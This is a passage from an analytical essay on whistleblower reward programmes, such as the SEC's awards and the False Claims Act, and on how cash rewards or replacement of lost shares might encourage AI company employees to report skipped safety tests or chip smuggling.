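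Awards may shrink further in a few years, because whistleblowers get a percentage of penalties and penalties have fallen. In fiscal 2026, the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, including $235 million that a court treated as already paid in another case (SEC, 2026). The remaining $860 million compares with about $3.6 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the adjusted figures in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

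### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Congress passed it in 1863 to catch suppliers who cheated the Union Army and greatly strengthened it in 1986.

According to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), the whistleblower files her suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates before the company has to respond. Most cases stay secret for about two years. The company may have to repay three times what it took. The department joins about a quarter of cases, and if one of these succeeds, the whistleblower gets 15–25% of the money recovered. If the department declines, she can continue alone and get 25–30% if she wins. Her lawyer usually takes around 30% of her share, according to *Can Whistleblowers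 Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis).

Only the first person to file a particular claim can pursue it. This rule reduces the volunteer's dilemma, because a witness who waits may lose the reward to a colleague.

An AI company could face such a suit if, to get paid under a federal contract, it falsely certified that it had run a required safety test. The act wouldn't apply if the company told the same lie only to the public.

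### Do rewards produce more reports?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. (For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins.) Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

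Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in all other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their staff are more likely to qualify for a False Claims Act reward.

The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between industries. But going by their percentages, only about one case in nine came from health care, so the 41% is based on roughly two dozen cases at most. Health care staff may also find fraud easier to recognise, since a false bill leaves a record. The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had an effect, though it covered only about two years after the act passed.

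Dey and colleagues had a better way to isolate the effect of money. Between 1994 and 2007, three US appeals courts made rulings that raised what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to gain from a False Claims Act suit. One ruling let whistleblowers increase the damages they claimed as a case went on. The study used 5,138 suits to compare courts in those regions with courts elsewhere, before and after each ruling.

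Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits in regions where rulings had improved the rewards, and there was no sign that they had moved their cases from other regions. The increase is modest, but the rulings only improved an existing reward. An AI programme would introduce a reward where there was none, which could have a larger effect.

### Are the extra reports any good?

After the rulings, the share of cases the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the share it joined should have fallen. The department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing.

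The longer investigations are ambiguous, because the extra suits could have slowed the staff down. One of the rulings also stopped the department from blocking settlements in cases it hadn't joined, which could have raised the settlement rate even if the reports were no better. Still, there is no sign that the reports got worse.

Rewards may do the most good by deterring fraud. Leder-Luis studied four groups of whistleblower cases in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The study compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on a weighted mix of similar treatments that the lawsuits hadn't affected. The cases produced $1.9 billion in settlements, and Medicare saved nearly $19 billion over five years. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million handling whistleblower suits in 2018.

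These were the largest cases with suitable data, so a typical case presumably saves much less. The savings didn't seem to harm patients. After lawsuits over one spinal procedure, doctors performed it less often on patients it was likely to harm and more often on those it was likely to help. Heemin Lee's research on state laws with similar rewards, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, also found that such laws can help deter fraud.

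Deterrence would be harder to measure at AI companies than in Medicare, which has a record of every bill. Nobody has a record of which safety tests AI companies run only because they fear a report.

### False reports and overloaded staff

Fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act suits in the study by Dey and colleagues ended in a settlement. Most therefore lacked merit or strong enough evidence, but someone still has to read such reports.

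Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators regularly fined innocent companies, a company would have less reason to obey the law, since it might be fined anyway. A false tip that an investigator quickly dismisses does little to weaken that incentive.

Reviewing tips still takes time. Beri and Baker cite a complaint that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift them. Even with 50, each person would have to review 520 tips in fiscal 2026, or about two every working day. The agency as a whole lost 17% of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026). The SEC can permanently bar people who make at least three frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

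Lawsuits filter out some weak claims before they reach the government, because a lawyer who gets paid only for winning has little reason to take a hopeless case. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett use a model to compare how well this court-based system and tips to an agency separate good information from bad. But lawsuits are too slow when an AI model is about to launch, so an AI regulator would do better to accept tips and hire enough technical staff to recognise the urgent ones.

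### Waiting for a bigger penalty

When a reward depends on the size of a fraud, a witness can gain by letting the fraud grow. In fiscal 2025, the SEC made awards to only 48 people and reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay. This doesn't show that rewards cause delay, because some of those who waited may have done so out of fear. People also have a reason to hurry, since a colleague might report first.

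With AI, the most valuable report is one that stops a dangerous launch. Before the launch, there may be no victims and only a small penalty, or none if the company hasn't yet broken a rule. If the reward is a percentage of the penalty, an engineer would earn more by reporting a disaster after it happened than by preventing it.

### Does money weaken moral motives?

Rewards might deter people who would otherwise report out of duty, if accepting one made them look greedy. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). Participants played employees who could report lawbreaking that benefited their firm and harmed members of the public. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether other people could express approval or disapproval.

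Rewards made people more likely to report, and didn't substantially weaken the effect of expecting to be judged by others. Expecting judgement encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm, but discouraged it when the public didn't. This could discourage reporting at AI companies, since few outsiders can tell how much a skipped test matters.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg found that setting a minimum fraud size for a reward can sometimes reduce reporting, and the SEC's $1 million threshold is similar. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experiments, which found that rewards generally increase reporting but that the evidence on moral motives conflicts, and they conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. That seems right for large rewards, but an AI programme should avoid a high minimum.

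### Do people skip the internal channel?

Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing did not fall. This is evidence against companies' worry that employees will take a problem straight to the government for the money, before anyone inside can fix it. In most cases brought by employees, the whistleblower said the company had ignored the problem. Only 6% said the company had opened an internal investigation.

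Most SEC whistleblowers used to report internally first, but JD Supra notes that the SEC no longer publishes the share who do, so we can't tell whether this has changed.

The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit awards to 10% for people who sue without using their employer's channel first. The institute is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The limit would be reasonable where the channel works, but it would also penalise people with good reason to fear using the channel, such as an engineer whose report about a launch would go to the executive who approved it.

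The institute also proposes a $15 million cap on awards, which it says would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. That cap would hardly affect the engineer's decision, because it is more than seven times the value of her shares.

### Why British regulators said no

In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. They had looked at the American programmes and saw no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They pointed out that rewards go to only a few people and do nothing to protect the rest. They also expected a reward programme to be expensive to run.

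They also worried that rewards might lead people to make malicious reports or lure colleagues into wrongdoing, and might weaken companies' internal channels. In court, a defence lawyer could attack the credibility of a witness who stood to profit from a conviction.

The regulators' claim about the evidence was too strong even then, because Dyck and colleagues had already published their health care results, and it is weaker now. Their point about witnesses is still reasonable, though it matters less when documents prove the case. They were also right that a reward does not replace protection, but a government can offer both.

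Other British agencies have since moved towards paying. In 2023 the competition regulator raised its maximum reward for information on cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In 2024 the director of the Serious Fraud Office called for paying whistleblowers. Since November 2025, the tax authority has offered 15–30% of the additional tax it collects because of a tip, if that tax is at least £1.5 million.

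### What would a percentage be worth at an AI company?

The average False Claims Act whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, according to Dey and colleagues. They estimated that whistleblowers lost up to $6,500 a year in income compared with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The expected reward would cover that loss for more than 20 years.

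These figures are a poor guide for AI staff. Most of the employees who sued had ordinary jobs. The study also estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so it couldn't detect if someone lost $2 million in shares but stayed in the same house.

California's SB 53 has no reward programme. If the state paid 10–30% of the maximum $1 million penalty, an engineer whose report led to that penalty would receive $100,000 to $300,000. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when the penalty exceeds $1 million.

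Given the engineer's starting beliefs, reporting under her own name would cost her $120,000 more than she would gain. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her report will lead to a penalty and an award, a $300,000 award is worth only $30,000 to her. Even an award of the entire $1 million penalty would be worth $100,000, so no percentage of that penalty would make up the difference.

A small award could still persuade people who have less to lose. A colleague with the same beliefs and $1 million in shares would need only $20,000 more to make reporting worthwhile, so the $30,000 would be enough. It could also be enough for the engineer if she reported anonymously. If anonymity cut her chance of being punished to 3% but also cut the chance of action to 20%, she would need only $10,000 more.

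She might get much more from the SEC. If the company's false safety summary misled investors and the SEC collected $20 million, she would get $2 million to $6 million. A 10% chance of that would be enough. But she would have to show that the company misled investors, and a company with a dangerous model may not have done so. The current system therefore offers AI staff more for reporting investor fraud than for reporting a danger to the public.

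### Larger penalties, fixed awards or replacement shares

The table shows several ways to close the gap, using the engineer's starting beliefs and assuming that she reports under her own name. Every row except the last gives her a 10% chance of an award. In the last row, she instead thinks a public fund would be 70% likely to replace her shares if she lost her job for reporting.

| Remedy | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does she report? |
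|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of a $1 million penalty | $120,000 | $210,000 | No |
| 30% of a $5 million penalty | $240,000 | $210,000 | Yes |
| Fixed award of $1.5 million | $240,000 | $210,000 | Yes |
| Replacement of lost shares | $90,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

Larger penalties would also deter companies directly. Beri and Baker recommend penalties high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that SB 53's framework rules cover, so it is probably far too small. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. A whistleblower's share of such a fine could be hundreds of times larger than the same share of California's, but EU law doesn't require member states to pay whistleblowers.

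The engineer needs a $1.2 million award at these odds, which would require a penalty of $4 million if she gets 30% of it, or $12 million if she gets 10%. A lawyer's fee would raise those figures. If her lawyer took 30% of the $1.5 million in the table, she would be left with $1.05 million, which is less than she needs, so she would keep quiet.

A fixed award doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so the government could pay it for a report that stopped harm before it happened. If awards exceeded penalties, the government would need another source of money. Beri and Baker also warn that an award larger than the penalty would let a whistleblower and a company break the law together and split the profit. Such collusion is unlikely at a company with revenue above $500 million, which would risk its reputation for a trivial sum, but a programme that covered small firms would have to guard against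 it.

Replacing lost shares would most directly address the engineer's fear. A public fund could pay her soon after a dismissal and then recover the money from her employer, so she wouldn't have to wait years for a court. It would also help staff whose employers refuse to protect their shares by contract. Because the fund would pay only people who had lost something, it wouldn't offer a windfall for inventing a report.

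The fund would have to decide whether the company had dismissed her for reporting, and value shares that may not trade publicly. She would also have to believe that the fund would pay. If she thought the chance of payment was only 50%, her expected cost would be $110,000 and she would stay silent. The fund also wouldn't help someone who stays silent mainly because she thinks nobody will act on her report.

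A government could replace lost shares and also pay a modest award when a report proves correct. The award would give people with no shares to protect, including many contractors, a reason to report.

### Tips about smuggled chips

Percentage rewards suit some AI offences much better, such as chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have found ways around the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions, can't inspect every warehouse and reseller abroad. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could alert it to cases.

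In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people 10–30% of the fines that result from their tips. Fines for breaking export controls can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. A shipping clerk who noticed false paperwork would have far less to lose and much more to gain than an AI engineer.

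The evidence in chip-smuggling cases is often simpler too. An investigator can check whether chips are in the building where the buyer said they would be, while experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But smugglers often work through shell companies, which may have no money left by the time they are fined. A fund that pooled fines from many cases could still pay the person who reported the smuggling.

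### An office for AI reports

Beri and Baker want a single office to handle reports from across the AI industry. They suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the penalties are very large, because AI staff who report give up lucrative careers. People who already have a strong incentive to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might get less. They would let people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and offer witness protection to anyone who faces threats of violence.

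They also recommend offering advice to people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. This could help with stress as well as legal questions. In a study they cite, half of the 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies developed stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Their most ambitious proposal is an international programme to help enforce future agreements on AI. If countries agreed to slow down, for example, each might suspect the others of cheating, and an insider could reveal a secret project that inspectors had missed. But a government running such a project probably wouldn't let a foreign office pay or protect its staff, so they might need help leaving the country before they could report.

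Beri and Baker advise governments to introduce rewards gradually, because a very generous programme might give companies an excuse to resist audits. They also note that the SEC's programme started slowly, perhaps because few people knew about it. Until a new AI office had a record of paying awards, an engineer with $2 million in shares would have little reason to think her chance of getting one was even 10%.
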